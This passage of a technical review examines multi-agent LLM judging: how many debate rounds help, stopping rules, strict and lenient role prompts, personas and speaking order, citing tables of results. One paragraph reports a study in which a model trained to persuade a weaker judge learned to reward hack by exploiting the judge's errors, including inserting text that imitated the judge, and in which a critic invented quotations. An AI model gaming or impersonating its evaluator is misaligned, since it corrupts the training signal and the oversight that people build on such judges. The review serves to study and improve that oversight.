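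Each round also lengthens the text that agents must read, which is how Chan and colleagues explained ChatEval's flat curve. In a debate before a judge, each extra round gives both sides another chance to persuade, including the side that is wrong. If agents only count each other's answers, then by the martingale argument their accuracy should not change on average, however many rounds they talk.

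### Rounds in a judges' discussion

Ma and colleagues followed their pairs of judge and critic through three rounds. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge. To measure bias, Ma and colleagues made four changes to the prompt and checked whether the final verdict survived:

- swapping the two answers (position bias);
- making one answer longer without improving it (verbosity bias);
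- adding a statement that most people prefer one of the answers (bandwagon bias);
- telling the agents to reason through the task before judging (chain-of-thought bias).

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same:

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ′]

Here yᵢ is the verdict on item i with the original prompt, and yᵢ′ is the verdict with the changed prompt. The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. If 350 of 480 verdicts stay the same, CR is 0.73.

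The table shows the results for R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B in both parts, on 480 pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

| Bias tested | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.702 |
| Verbosity | 0.736 | 0.654 | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| Bandwagon | 0.728 | 0.687 | 0.681 | 0.685 |
| Chain of thought | 0.795 | 0.723 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

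Consistency drops in the first round and then stays almost level. Ma and colleagues tested nine pairings of four models on two benchmarks, and consistency fell in round 1 in all 72 combinations of pairing, benchmark and bias. The 95% confidence interval for the average fall was 0.066 to 0.100. Later rounds made no significant difference, apart from a tiny recovery for bandwagon bias in round 3. The choice of critic mattered a good deal. With the same judge on MT-Bench, position consistency fell to 0.754 with Llama-3.3-70B as the critic and to 0.594 with DeepSeek-V3.

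Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't quite establish this. The consistency rate counts every difference between two runs, including those due to chance, and a discussion has more steps where chance can affect the verdict. The instruction to disagree may also make verdicts less stable. Lower consistency on all four tests therefore fits general instability about as well as it fits stronger bias, especially as reasoning before judging might improve a verdict. Running each discussion twice with an unchanged prompt would separate the two explanations. A consistent judge also isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always prefers the longer answer will pass the swapping test perfectly.

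Two further experiments suggest that the drop in consistency comes from the exchange with the critic rather than from reading other opinions. In the first, a "meta-judge" read independent verdicts from several models and either picked the best or wrote its own. Its consistency was on average only 0.014 below a single judge's, and the difference was not significant with three or four models in the pool. In the second, the critic was a model modified with PINE, a method that makes a model insensitive to answer order. GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench then rose with each round, from 0.817 to 0.825 to 0.831, compared with 0.793 alone. Llama-3.3-70B also improved from round to round, but on the second benchmark it was at 0.788 after three rounds, still below the 0.823 it scored alone. More rounds may therefore help when the critic is less biased than the judge, though not always enough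 to make up for the initial drop.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of one model judged each item and then discussed it for up to ten rounds. In four of the six datasets, they chose the better of two responses. Discussion was more accurate than a majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, less accurate in six and equally accurate in one. Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% when judging whether statements about sport were plausible. Many of the other differences were smaller than their standard errors.

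Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion beats the initial vote if, among other conditions, at least one judge starts from the right interpretation of the task and the judges update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The six losses suggest that real panels don't always meet these conditions. In their tests on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairwise comparisons, the number of correct judges per item varied widely at round 0. By round 2, either all seven judges were right or all seven were wrong on most items, which left little for later rounds to change.

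### Rounds in a debate before a judge

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a clear benefit from debate, most of it in the first round. Their system decides whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is unsafe. A critic looks for safety violations, a defender offers milder readings, and a separate judge reads the exchange and gives a risk score. In the main version, all three run on Qwen3-14B. The kappas below measure agreement with human labels on a benchmark of 11,100 replies.

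| Maximum rounds | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round supplies about three quarters of the gain. With three rounds, the small model comes close to GPT-4o judging alone, which scored 0.759 at $9.03. Lin and colleagues attribute the slight decline after round 3, from 0.733 to 0.722, to noise and accumulating errors. However, the first round adds $1.63 and the fifth only $0.30, mainly because a debate ends early if both sides name the same risk level or an agent repeats an earlier turn. Few replies can have gone to a fifth round, so the decline comes from a small part of the benchmark, and the kappas are given without margins of error. It is safer to conclude that rounds four and five brought no benefit than that they did harm.

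Unlike the judge in Lin and colleagues' system, which can read the reply under dispute, the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) could not see the evidence. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose. In debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, model judges did best after one or two rounds. As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level. These models are long out of date, but few later studies have varied the length of a debate so directly.

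Consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, improved with more rounds. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive as the questioning went on. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to defer to the consultant. In a debate where the judge asks no questions, an extra round contains only what the debaters choose to add.

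Khan and colleagues thought that the wrong debater might become more persuasive over time, partly because the right one chose poor quotations. In a separate experiment with human judges, the right debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts, and debaters often repeated quotations from earlier rounds. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated the debaters' draft arguments, the wrong side's drafts became less convincing in later rounds, so the explanation may apply only to weaker judges. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments, the minimum that lets a debater criticise its opponent in round 2 and defend itself in round 3.

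Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the value of such a reply during training. A model learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answers were correct. When it was the only speaker, it learned to reward hack by exploiting the judge's errors, for instance by inserting text that imitated the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer declined as training went on.

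Kenton and colleagues then added a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, making one and a half rounds in the terms used here. Preliminary experiments with the standard judge showed no advantage. They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. This judge's performance and the solver's accuracy both improved with each added turn, from one to three. With three turns, accuracy almost matched what the standard judge achieved with two.

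The critic still invented quotations, and the solver replied in bold type and capitals. But the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it was given a rebuttal.

An extra turn helped a weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, whereas extra rounds hurt weaker judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study. The experiments differ in many ways, but the timing of the extra turns seems especially relevant. In the 2026 study, the third turn was the solver's first chance to answer an accusation, and word limits kept it short. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges lost accuracy in rounds that came after both sides had already had a chance to reply. A designer might therefore allow one reply to each serious objection and add more only with evidence that they help. A stronger judge may not need even that one reply. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and others that found no significant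 benefit from additional turns.

### Stopping when the verdicts settle

Instead of fixing the number of rounds in advance, Hu and colleagues stop when the panel's accuracy has stabilised. After each round, they count how many of the k judges are right on each item and fit a statistical model to the counts for the whole dataset:

Sₜ ~ wₜ BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − wₜ) BB(k, α₂, β₂)

Sₜ is the number of correct judges after round t. BB is the beta-binomial distribution. Some items are harder than others, so it first draws the chance that a judge is right, ψ, from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. It then draws the number of correct judges as if each of the k judges had that chance. Mixing two such distributions in the proportions wₜ and 1 − wₜ lets the model describe a panel whose judges are nearly all right on some items and nearly all wrong on others. The program estimates all five parameters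 again after every round.

It then compares the fitted distribution of ψ with the one from the round before:

Dₜ = max |Fₜ(ψ) − Fₜ₋₁(ψ)|

Fₜ(ψ) is the proportion of items for which the chance of a correct verdict after round t is at most ψ. Dₜ, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between F for one round and F for the next at any value of ψ. For example, if 30% of items are at or below 0.5 after one round and 33% after the next, the gap at ψ = 0.5 is 0.03. Discussion stops once Dₜ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Requiring the second round guards against stopping too early. On one dataset, Dₜ for Gemini-2.0-Flash dropped below 0.05 by round 3, rose above it again and settled below it only from round 6.

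Across the 22 combinations, the rule stopped after two to eight rounds, about five on average, instead of ten. Accuracy was never more than 1.03 points below the ten-round result. The rule probably cuts calls by less than half, though, because an item's discussion already ends once all seven judges agree.

The rule counts correct verdicts, so it needs an answer key, and it pools all the items, so it gives one number of rounds for a whole dataset. It should therefore be used on a labelled development set, to fix the number before the real run. The rule also detects when a panel has stopped changing, which may not be when it was most accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B on the sports statements, it stopped after seven rounds with 73.7% accuracy, although a plain vote scored 81.8%. Any search for the right number of rounds should therefore include zero, which means a plain vote.

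Other rules decide when to stop separately for each item. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's sequential probability ratio test to a score of how much the agents agree. After each round, the test adds up the evidence for and against consensus and ends the debate when the total crosses a preset limit. Lin and colleagues' rule is simpler and needs no answer key, since it only checks whether the two sides agree or have begun to repeat themselves. These rules save money on easy items, but they will also stop a panel that has agreed on the wrong verdict.

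### Counting corrected and spoiled verdicts

A tester can choose the number of rounds for a particular panel from a single run on labelled items. The run uses the longest discussion worth paying for, with early stopping switched off, and saves every agent's verdict after every round. The tester then applies the decision rule to each round's saved verdicts as if the discussion had ended there. This gives the accuracy for every shorter length, on the same items and from the same first judgements.

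The next step is to compare the panel's verdicts before and after each round. A round corrects an item if the verdict goes from wrong to right and spoils it if the verdict goes from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the number corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of items. If the panel gives scores, the counts are instead of scores that move closer to the human score and scores that move further away. In a debate before a judge, the debaters' positions are fixed, so the verdicts to compare come from fresh copies of the judge, each given the transcript up to a different round.

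Here is an example with invented numbers. Five judges compare 200 pairs of answers and take a majority vote.

| After round | Corrected in this round | Spoiled in this round | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 140 | 70.0% |
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 141 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 140 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 140 | 70.0% |

The panel changed a verdict 62 times during discussion, which a plot of accuracy would not show. Some verdicts changed and then changed back. Between round 0 and round 3, 21 items went from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong, so accuracy is the same even though about a fifth of the items end with a different verdict.

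The corrected and spoiled items may well differ in a way the researcher can use. Suppose that 16 of the corrected items and 8 of the spoiled ones began with a 3–2 vote, while the other 5 corrected and 13 spoiled items began with a 4–1 vote. Discussing only the 3–2 items would have given 148 right verdicts, or 74%, with fewer model calls. Because the researcher would have chosen this rule after seeing the results, it needs a test on new items before anyone relies on it.

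Real panels can show the same balance. When Hao and colleagues' agents read each other's reasoning instead of reconsidering alone, 107 majority answers became right and 107 became wrong. Accuracy on the 4,900 questions was 77.35% either way, but discussion used 57% more tokens. Compared with the first vote, reconsidering alone had already corrected 130 majority answers and made 75 others wrong. A researcher who compared only the first and final votes would have credited discussion with an improvement that the agents also achieved by reconsidering alone.

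The count should therefore include a control in which agents receive the same request to revise and their own previous verdict, but nothing from the other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses this control with ten agents over three rounds of problem-solving, and adds another in which agents read each other's reasoning about unrelated problems. If a panel changes as much after reading irrelevant text as after reading relevant arguments, the content of the arguments can't explain the change. The irrelevant text may still help a little, for instance by showing a useful format or a way of doing a calculation.

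### When the early rounds of a long run mislead

The early rounds of a long discussion can stand in for a short discussion only if the agents would behave the same way in both. They may behave differently if the prompt tells them how long the discussion will last. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* forbids a concluding paragraph "because more rounds may follow". A judge who reads only the first round therefore sees arguments without the conclusions that a real one-round debate would probably include. Agents who know that a round is the last may also compromise to finish, or use an argument they had been holding back.

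Length limits cause a similar problem. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a three-round debate, or 150 words per speech. If a researcher keeps the same total for every length, each speech has 450 words in a one-round debate and 75 in a six-round debate, so the first round of the six-round debate is a poor substitute for the one-round debate. A solver trained with a rebuttal turn, as in Kenton and colleagues' study, may also write its opening differently from one that speaks only once.

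Recording the verdicts can affect the discussion. Qian measured the probability that two open models gave to the option they had already chosen. Once a model had stated its choice, that probability stayed close to 100%, and it shifted by at most 3 points after another agent objected. Panel members who state a verdict after every round may therefore be less likely to change it than members who state one only at the end. If the finished system will ask for a verdict only once, it is better to collect the intermediate verdicts in separate calls and keep them out of the discussion history.

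A quick check is to run discussions that actually stop at the length that looks best, on a sample of the items, with the same saved first judgements and the prompts they would have in use. Both the short and the long version need a few repeats. If the short discussions differ from the early rounds of the long ones by more than the repeats differ among themselves, each length needs its own run.

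## Assigning roles to the judges

Papers on multi-agent judging use "role" for a persona, a stance or a function, and each can change a verdict in its own way.

A persona gives a judge a point of view, such as a scientist's or a social worker's, which should change what it looks for. For example, a psychologist persona might lead a judge to weigh the tone of advice about stress, while a scientist persona might lead it to look for evidence. A stance sets how demanding a judge is or which side it takes, as with a strict judge, a lenient judge or a devil's advocate. A strict judge may consider the same features as a lenient one but require more for a high mark. A function is a job in the procedure. For example, an analyst breaks the item into parts, an advocate argues for one answer, and a final decider reads the others' responses and gives the verdict. Functions determine what each agent reads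 and whose opinion counts, so changing them can also change the decision rule.

Role prompts often mix these. The skeptic in *More Debate, Same Evidence* looks for contradictions and missing support, which is a stance, but it alone also has a veto (a majority of two overrides it). A persona can carry a stance too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors with political views. Conservative jurors gave higher severity scores than neutral jurors, who gave higher scores than liberal ones, so varying the panel's politics also varied its strictness.

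A simple model separates the two effects. Write the score that a judge with role r gives to item i as

sᵢᵣ = aᵢ + bᵣ + dᵢᵣ.

Here aᵢ is the score the model would give item i without a role, bᵣ is the amount by which role r raises or lowers every score, and dᵢᵣ is the role's additional effect on that item's score. If a role only changes strictness, d is zero. If a strict judge then takes off 0.6 points and a lenient one adds 0.2, every essay's average falls by 0.2 and the ranking stays the same. Subtracting 0.2 from one neutral judge's scores would give the same result with half the calls. Roles can improve a ranking only through d, so the case for diverse roles depends on whether d brings scores closer to human ones.

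### A role ablation on essays and summaries

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of assigning judges a stance. Its judges hold discussions to grade texts rather than to answer questions. They graded 600 Korean essays, each also marked by two people for content, organisation and expression, and 700 English news summaries with human ratings on four criteria. Six models served as judges: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5.

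In the main configuration, a strict and a lenient judge, both running on the same model, scored the text separately at round 0. They then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own in four further rounds. The verdict was the average of their final scores. Song and colleagues suspected that two things could cause trouble, the roles themselves and anchoring on the other judge's numbers, and chose the other configurations to separate them. The table shows averages over the six models and includes a lenient judge alone, from an appendix to the paper. Lower RMSE and higher Spearman correlation (ρ) are better.

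| Configuration | Essays: RMSE | ρ | Mean score | Summaries: RMSE | ρ | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.572 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.228 |
| Two neutral judges, discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |
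| Strict and lenient, discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
| The same with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |
| Human raters | | | 3.486 | | | 4.285 |

Comparing the strict judge alone with the single judge isolates the effect of the role text. Comparing two neutral judges with the single judge isolates the effect of discussion, and comparing the strict and lenient pair with the neutral pair isolates the effect of roles within a discussion. The last two discussions differ only in whether the judges see each other's numbers.

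The roles caused most of the increase in RMSE. Discussion between a strict and a lenient judge raised the error on essays from 0.644 to 0.935, while discussion between neutral judges raised it only to 0.733. Most of the neutral judges' increase came from one model, Gemma3-12B, whose error rose from 0.643 to 1.035 when two neutral copies discussed the essays. On summaries, the neutral pair did about as well as the single judge.

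On its own, the strict judge lowered the average essay score by 0.6 points but ranked the essays about as well as the single judge (0.499 against 0.504, p = 0.54), as we would expect from a role with a large b and little useful d. Discussion did make the essay rankings worse, but about two thirds of that loss occurred even with neutral judges, compared with less than a quarter on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that role prompting, more than interaction, explains the poor results. Their data support this well for the level of the scores, but less well for the ranking of the essays.

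A tester can correct the level of the scores by adding a constant to each one, though this doesn't change their ranking. RMSE squared is the square of the average shift plus the variance of the errors around that shift. With Qwen3.5-27B, the strict and lenient pair ended with a mean essay score of 2.32, which was 1.17 below the human raters' mean, and an RMSE of 1.281. The shift therefore accounts for roughly five sixths of the squared error, and adding 1.17 to every score would reduce the RMSE to about 0.5.

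### Why the strict judge prevails

Discussion between the two judges ended at a lower score than the average of what each gives alone. On essays, it ended at 2.90, compared with an average of 3.15, and on summaries at 3.83, compared with 3.95. Song and colleagues call this strict-stance dominance. It developed during the rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's average on the essays fell from 3.08 at round 0 to 2.45 at the end. Agreement between the judges did not indicate accuracy. The two Qwen3.5-9B judges started a full point apart and were within 0.09 of each other after one round, but their scores were far below those of the human raters.

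Judges may find criticism more persuasive than praise, since a critic can point to a flaw in the text. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) provides some support from another task, judging whether an AI agent has completed its work. On four of five datasets, a false hint that the agent had failed changed more of the judge's correct verdicts than a false hint that it had succeeded (61% against 34% on one dataset). On the fifth, where most of the work was good, the pattern reversed (21% against 36%).

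The wording of Song and colleagues' prompts may also be part of the cause. In the revision rounds on essays, the prompts permit the strict judge to raise its score for a criterion it judged too harshly ("You may raise the score"), but order the lenient judge to lower its score for any criterion it rated highly without evidence ("Lower the score"). On summaries, where the two instructions are parallel, the pull beyond the midpoint is about half as large (0.12 points, against 0.25 on essays). The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a suspicion, but rerunning the essays with parallel wording would be an easy way to test it.

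They also report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measured both effects from the human average, and the single judge already scored below that. Measured from the single judge, the strict role moved essay scores by −0.61 and the lenient role by +0.23. On summaries, the shifts were −0.26 and +0.29, so neither role was clearly stronger there. The single judge's prompt for summaries already calls it a "strict and consistent evaluator", which probably makes the strict role's shift smaller and the lenient role's larger. The lenient judge's low RMSE is weak evidence that it judged well, because human raters gave high marks on both tasks and anything that raises scores therefore reduces the error. The lenient judge also ranked the texts worse than the single judge did.

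Hiding the numbers roughly doubled the final gap between the two judges on essays, from 0.18 to 0.39 points, and tripled it on summaries. The RMSE rose on both. Anchoring on visible scores is therefore an unlikely cause of the original loss. However, the masking replaced every number in a judge's reasons with a placeholder, which would also remove any date or figure that the judge quoted from the text.

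Song and colleagues also gave the two roles to different models and then swapped them. The RMSE on essays was 1.143 with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma3-27B as the lenient one, and 0.746 with the roles reversed. This fits how the models behave alone, since the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's error from 0.640 to 1.055 but Gemma3-27B's only from 0.528 to 0.584. Swapping the roles between Gemma3-27B and Gemma3-12B changed the error by just 0.05. None of the four mixed pairs beat Gemma3-27B as a single judge. The experiment didn't include a mixed pair with neutral prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the roles and how much from adding a weaker partner.

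Averaged over the six models, the single judge beat the strict and lenient pair on both tasks (p < 0.0001 in a paired bootstrap that resampled the texts 10,000 times). The gap varied widely by model. On essays, the single judge and the pair were practically equal with Gemma3-27B (p = 0.85) and Gemma3-4B (p = 0.69), but GPT-4o-mini's error more than doubled with the pair, from 0.518 to 1.207. The test treats the six models as fixed, so its p-values apply to other texts but not to other models. This limitation matters because all six are small or old by current standards.

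Song and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one pair of roles, always ran the same number of rounds, and combined the final scores only by averaging. A different decision rule, or roles that are not opposites, could change the result.

### Analysts, advocates and deciders

Researchers can test what a function contributes by removing the agent that performs it. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, did this with a judge that rewards a model for good research ideas during training. The judge compares each idea with the abstract of a published paper on the same problem and accepts it if the core method matches. A wrong acceptance is worse than a wrong rejection because the model can learn to exploit it.

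The starting panel had four agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B. A Moderator kept the discussion on methods, an Analyst broke the idea and the abstract into components and compared them, a Critic challenged the Analyst's reasoning, and an Evaluator read everything and decided. Salimi and colleagues tested the variants on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. Precision is the share of ideas accepted by the panel that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of ideas accepted by the experts that the panel also accepted.

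Without the Analyst, precision fell to 0.780, apparently because no agent checked superficial matches part by part. Without the Evaluator, precision was perfect but recall fell to 0.033. Precision and recall were 0.977 and 0.205 without the Moderator, and 0.897 and 0.322 without the Critic. Salimi and colleagues finally chose two Analysts and an Evaluator, replacing the specialist Critic with a second Analyst. This setup had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.300.

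These ratios are based on few ideas. The reported accuracies imply that the experts accepted about 55 of the 177 ideas, so the panel without an Evaluator found about two of those. The final panel found 16 or 17 and accepted no bad ones. A single judge, in one call, found about 27 and wrongly accepted about five. Its overall accuracy was also higher, at 82% compared with the final panel's 78%. The panel is better as a training signal, and the single judge is better if accepting a bad idea and rejecting a good one are equally harmful.

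It is also unclear how much of this is due to the functions. Removing the Evaluator changes the decision rule too, because the panel must then reach its verdict some other way. Removing any agent leaves less text and fewer calls. Salimi and colleagues compared more than fifty prompting strategies, and then the panels, on the same 177 ideas, so the perfect precision may not hold on new ones.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) combines functions with personas. Advocates defend each of two answers, and an agent called the judge scores the defences and gives feedback. Five jurors then read the transcript and vote without talking to one another. Their personas are a retired ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur. In the one-round version, three advocates per answer write in parallel and the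 system merges their arguments. In the longer version, one advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds.

With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, D3 matched human preferences on 85.1% of MT-Bench comparisons in the one-round version and 86.3% in the longer one, compared with 72.5% for a single judge. The ablation varies the jury:

| Jury | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 0.45 |
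| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 0.47 |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 0.54 |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 0.58 |

Harrasse and colleagues attribute 8.8 points to the larger jury and 3.8 to the personas. The 3.8 comes from a like-for-like comparison, but the 8.8 is doubtful because the single juror's accuracy and kappa are identical to those of the plain single judge, which reads no debate. If the single-juror result is actually the plain judge's, the 8.8 points include whatever the advocates contributed. The gain also seems large for a bigger jury alone. Five jurors who were each right 72.5% of the time and made fully independent errors would reach 87% by majority vote, but copies of one model rarely make errors that are close to independent. No ablation removes the advocates or the scoring judge, so the paper does not measure what either adds.

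Having some variety in the jury mattered more than which personas were in it. Ten random sets of five personas, drawn from a pool of fifty, averaged 85.9%, close to the hand-picked set's 86.1%, while jurors without personas scored 82.7%. The reported benefit of personas was 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but only 0.5 on objective ones such as coding and maths. Even with personas, neither task group reaches the overall score of 85.1%, so the split must leave out some questions or use others.

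### Different viewpoints or a moved threshold

D3 and ChatEval are among the best evidence for diverse personas. In ChatEval, only agents with different roles beat the single judge. Both results come from models that are now long out of date. Diverse personas could plausibly help on subjective tasks, where there is more than one reasonable thing to notice. But D3's jurors differed more in their explanations than in their verdicts. The average similarity between two jurors' explanations was 0.31 with personas and 0.67 without, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Two jurors with different personas still gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time.

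The sceptical view is that giving the same model a persona adds no knowledge and mostly moves the threshold for a good mark. Instructions about strictness can move this threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models changed between 32% and 70.5% of their safety verdicts when a lenient rubric replaced a strict one. At least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe.

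Accuracy can stay almost the same while the kinds of errors judges make change. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, check 600 answers to hard exam questions against the correct answer. A longer, more detailed prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, at around 96.5%, but the share of errors that were wrong acceptances fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. A study of roles should therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

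Models also differ in how much a role changes their judgments. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave single judges six role prompts, including a strict and a lenient one, and asked them to mark solutions to maths, science and reasoning questions against a reference answer. When the judges had to answer in at most ten tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the roles, but the lenient role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by ten points, apparently because the model accepted reasonable attempts with wrong answers. When the judges could reason at length, the strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by twelve points by making it reject correct answers.

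In their tests, all six roles made Qwen3-4B's short verdicts more accurate. The strict role raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0%, and the lenient role raised it to 89.7%. All six roles lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy. Opposite instructions moved accuracy in the same direction, which suggests that the models were reacting to the extra text, or to some phrase the prompts share, rather than to the stance.

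Using different models instead of different roles makes the errors of a panel's members only somewhat less correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where panels answer questions rather than grade texts, the correlation between two members' errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. In Dooskin's web-page tests, panels that mixed two models or two prompts did about as well as panels of one judge. Separately configured judges agreed with each other (kappa of at least 0.74) much more than with the real outcomes (about 0.2).

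On this evidence, it is safest to assume that a role moves the judge's threshold until a test shows otherwise. This assumption is well supported for strict and lenient judges, but less settled for personas on subjective tasks, because none of these studies has repeated D3's jury comparison with current models.

### The minimum controls for a claim about roles

1. **Identical neutral roles.** Run the same discussion with the same number of agents and rounds, but give every agent the same neutral prompt. Any claim that roles help or hurt should rest on the difference from this panel. For functional roles, replace an agent with a neutral one instead of deleting it, so that the number of calls stays the same. If the agent makes the final decision, write down the rule that takes over.

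2. **Each role alone.** Run every role as a single judge on all the items, and report its average score, its ranking and both types of error. The average of the separate scores shows what the roles would give without discussion, and the distance from there to the panel's verdict is the effect of talking. If a role alone changes the level but not the ranking, try correcting the neutral judge by a constant, fitted on separate labelled items, before paying for a panel.

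3. **Roles swapped between models.** If the panel mixes models, run every assignment of roles to models, and add a panel of the same models with neutral prompts. Otherwise a result about strict judges may really be about the model that happened to play one. If all the agents run on one model, repeat the comparison on at least one other.

4. **At least two wordings of each role.** Write them independently, with similar length and equally forceful instructions for opposing roles. Then compare the gap between two wordings of one role with the gap between two roles. If the wordings differ as much as the roles do, the study has found an effect of phrasing.

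The last control matters because ordinary paraphrases can change many verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five wordings of the same judging instructions, which human readers had rated as describing the same task. Average agreement across wordings was 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, compared with 0.89 for repeated runs with one wording and 0.80 for people working from the different wordings. The wordings differed in how they framed the judge's role, among other things, but no single kind of difference consistently explained the disagreement, so a researcher can't predict which phrase in a role prompt will matter.

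## Letting arguments be exchanged in turn or at the same time

After fixing the models, roles and number of rounds, a designer still has to decide when each agent reads the others' arguments, which determines who can respond to whom.

### Who can answer whom

Suppose Alice and Bob argue before a judge for two rounds. In a sequential exchange, Alice writes her opening from the question alone, and Bob reads it before writing his. In round 2, Alice replies to Bob's opening, and Bob reads her reply before writing the last speech. Bob has answered both of Alice's speeches, but Alice has answered only one of his and cannot challenge his final claims. In a simultaneous exchange, each writes an opening without seeing the other's, and then each replies to the other's opening. Each answers one speech, and both final speeches go unanswered.

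In a debate of R rounds where the speakers take turns, the second speaker can answer R speeches and the first can answer R − 1. If they speak simultaneously, each can answer R − 1. The difference matters most in short debates. In a one-round debate, only the second speaker can rebut if they take turns, and neither can if they speak simultaneously. Giving the first speaker a short closing reply means both get the same number of replies, but it also gives the first speaker the last word.

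Speaking last is much less useful in a panel, because the members themselves vote. Suppose three judges speak in turn and the system counts the verdicts in their final messages. In the final round, the first judge can still influence the other two votes, while the last judge can't influence any. In round 1, the first judge also gives an opinion before the others have committed themselves. Speaking last may therefore be the worst position for persuading a panel, even if it is the best for persuading a separate judge.

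### Three kinds of order

Speaking order is easy to confuse with two other orders, both of which concern how the prompt presents finished text to a judge.

| Order | What changes if it is reversed | What the reversal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | who writes first, and so who can answer what | a new debate or discussion |
| Presentation order of the transcript | whose speech the judge reads first in each round | the same speeches and another judge call |
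| Position of the answers | which answer the prompt lists first | the same speeches, with any labels such as "answer A" changed, and another judge call |

A tester can reverse the order of the speeches in a transcript only if the exchange was simultaneous. In a sequential debate, Bob's speech replies to Alice's from the same round, so printing it above Alice's would put the reply before the claim.

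Experiments often tie these orders together. If Alice always speaks first, appears first in the transcript and defends the first answer, any of the three could lead a judge to prefer her side. The position of the correct answer matters too. A later paper, citing private communication with Khan and colleagues, reports that they always listed the correct answer first when they showed the judge each debate only once. This would make a judge that tends to choose the first answer look more accurate than it is. Their remedy was to show the judge the same debate again with the order swapped.

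### Debates before a judge

The broadest comparison of sequential and simultaneous debates, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), found no significant difference in judges' accuracy. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers to 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The judges were also language models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, and all are now long out of date. The researchers concluded that it was unimportant that the second debater had the last word in sequential debates.

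That conclusion holds for average accuracy, which can hide an advantage for one speaker. A judge that leans towards the second speaker will be right more often when the true side speaks second and less often when the true side speaks first. If the true side speaks second half the time, the gains and losses can cancel.

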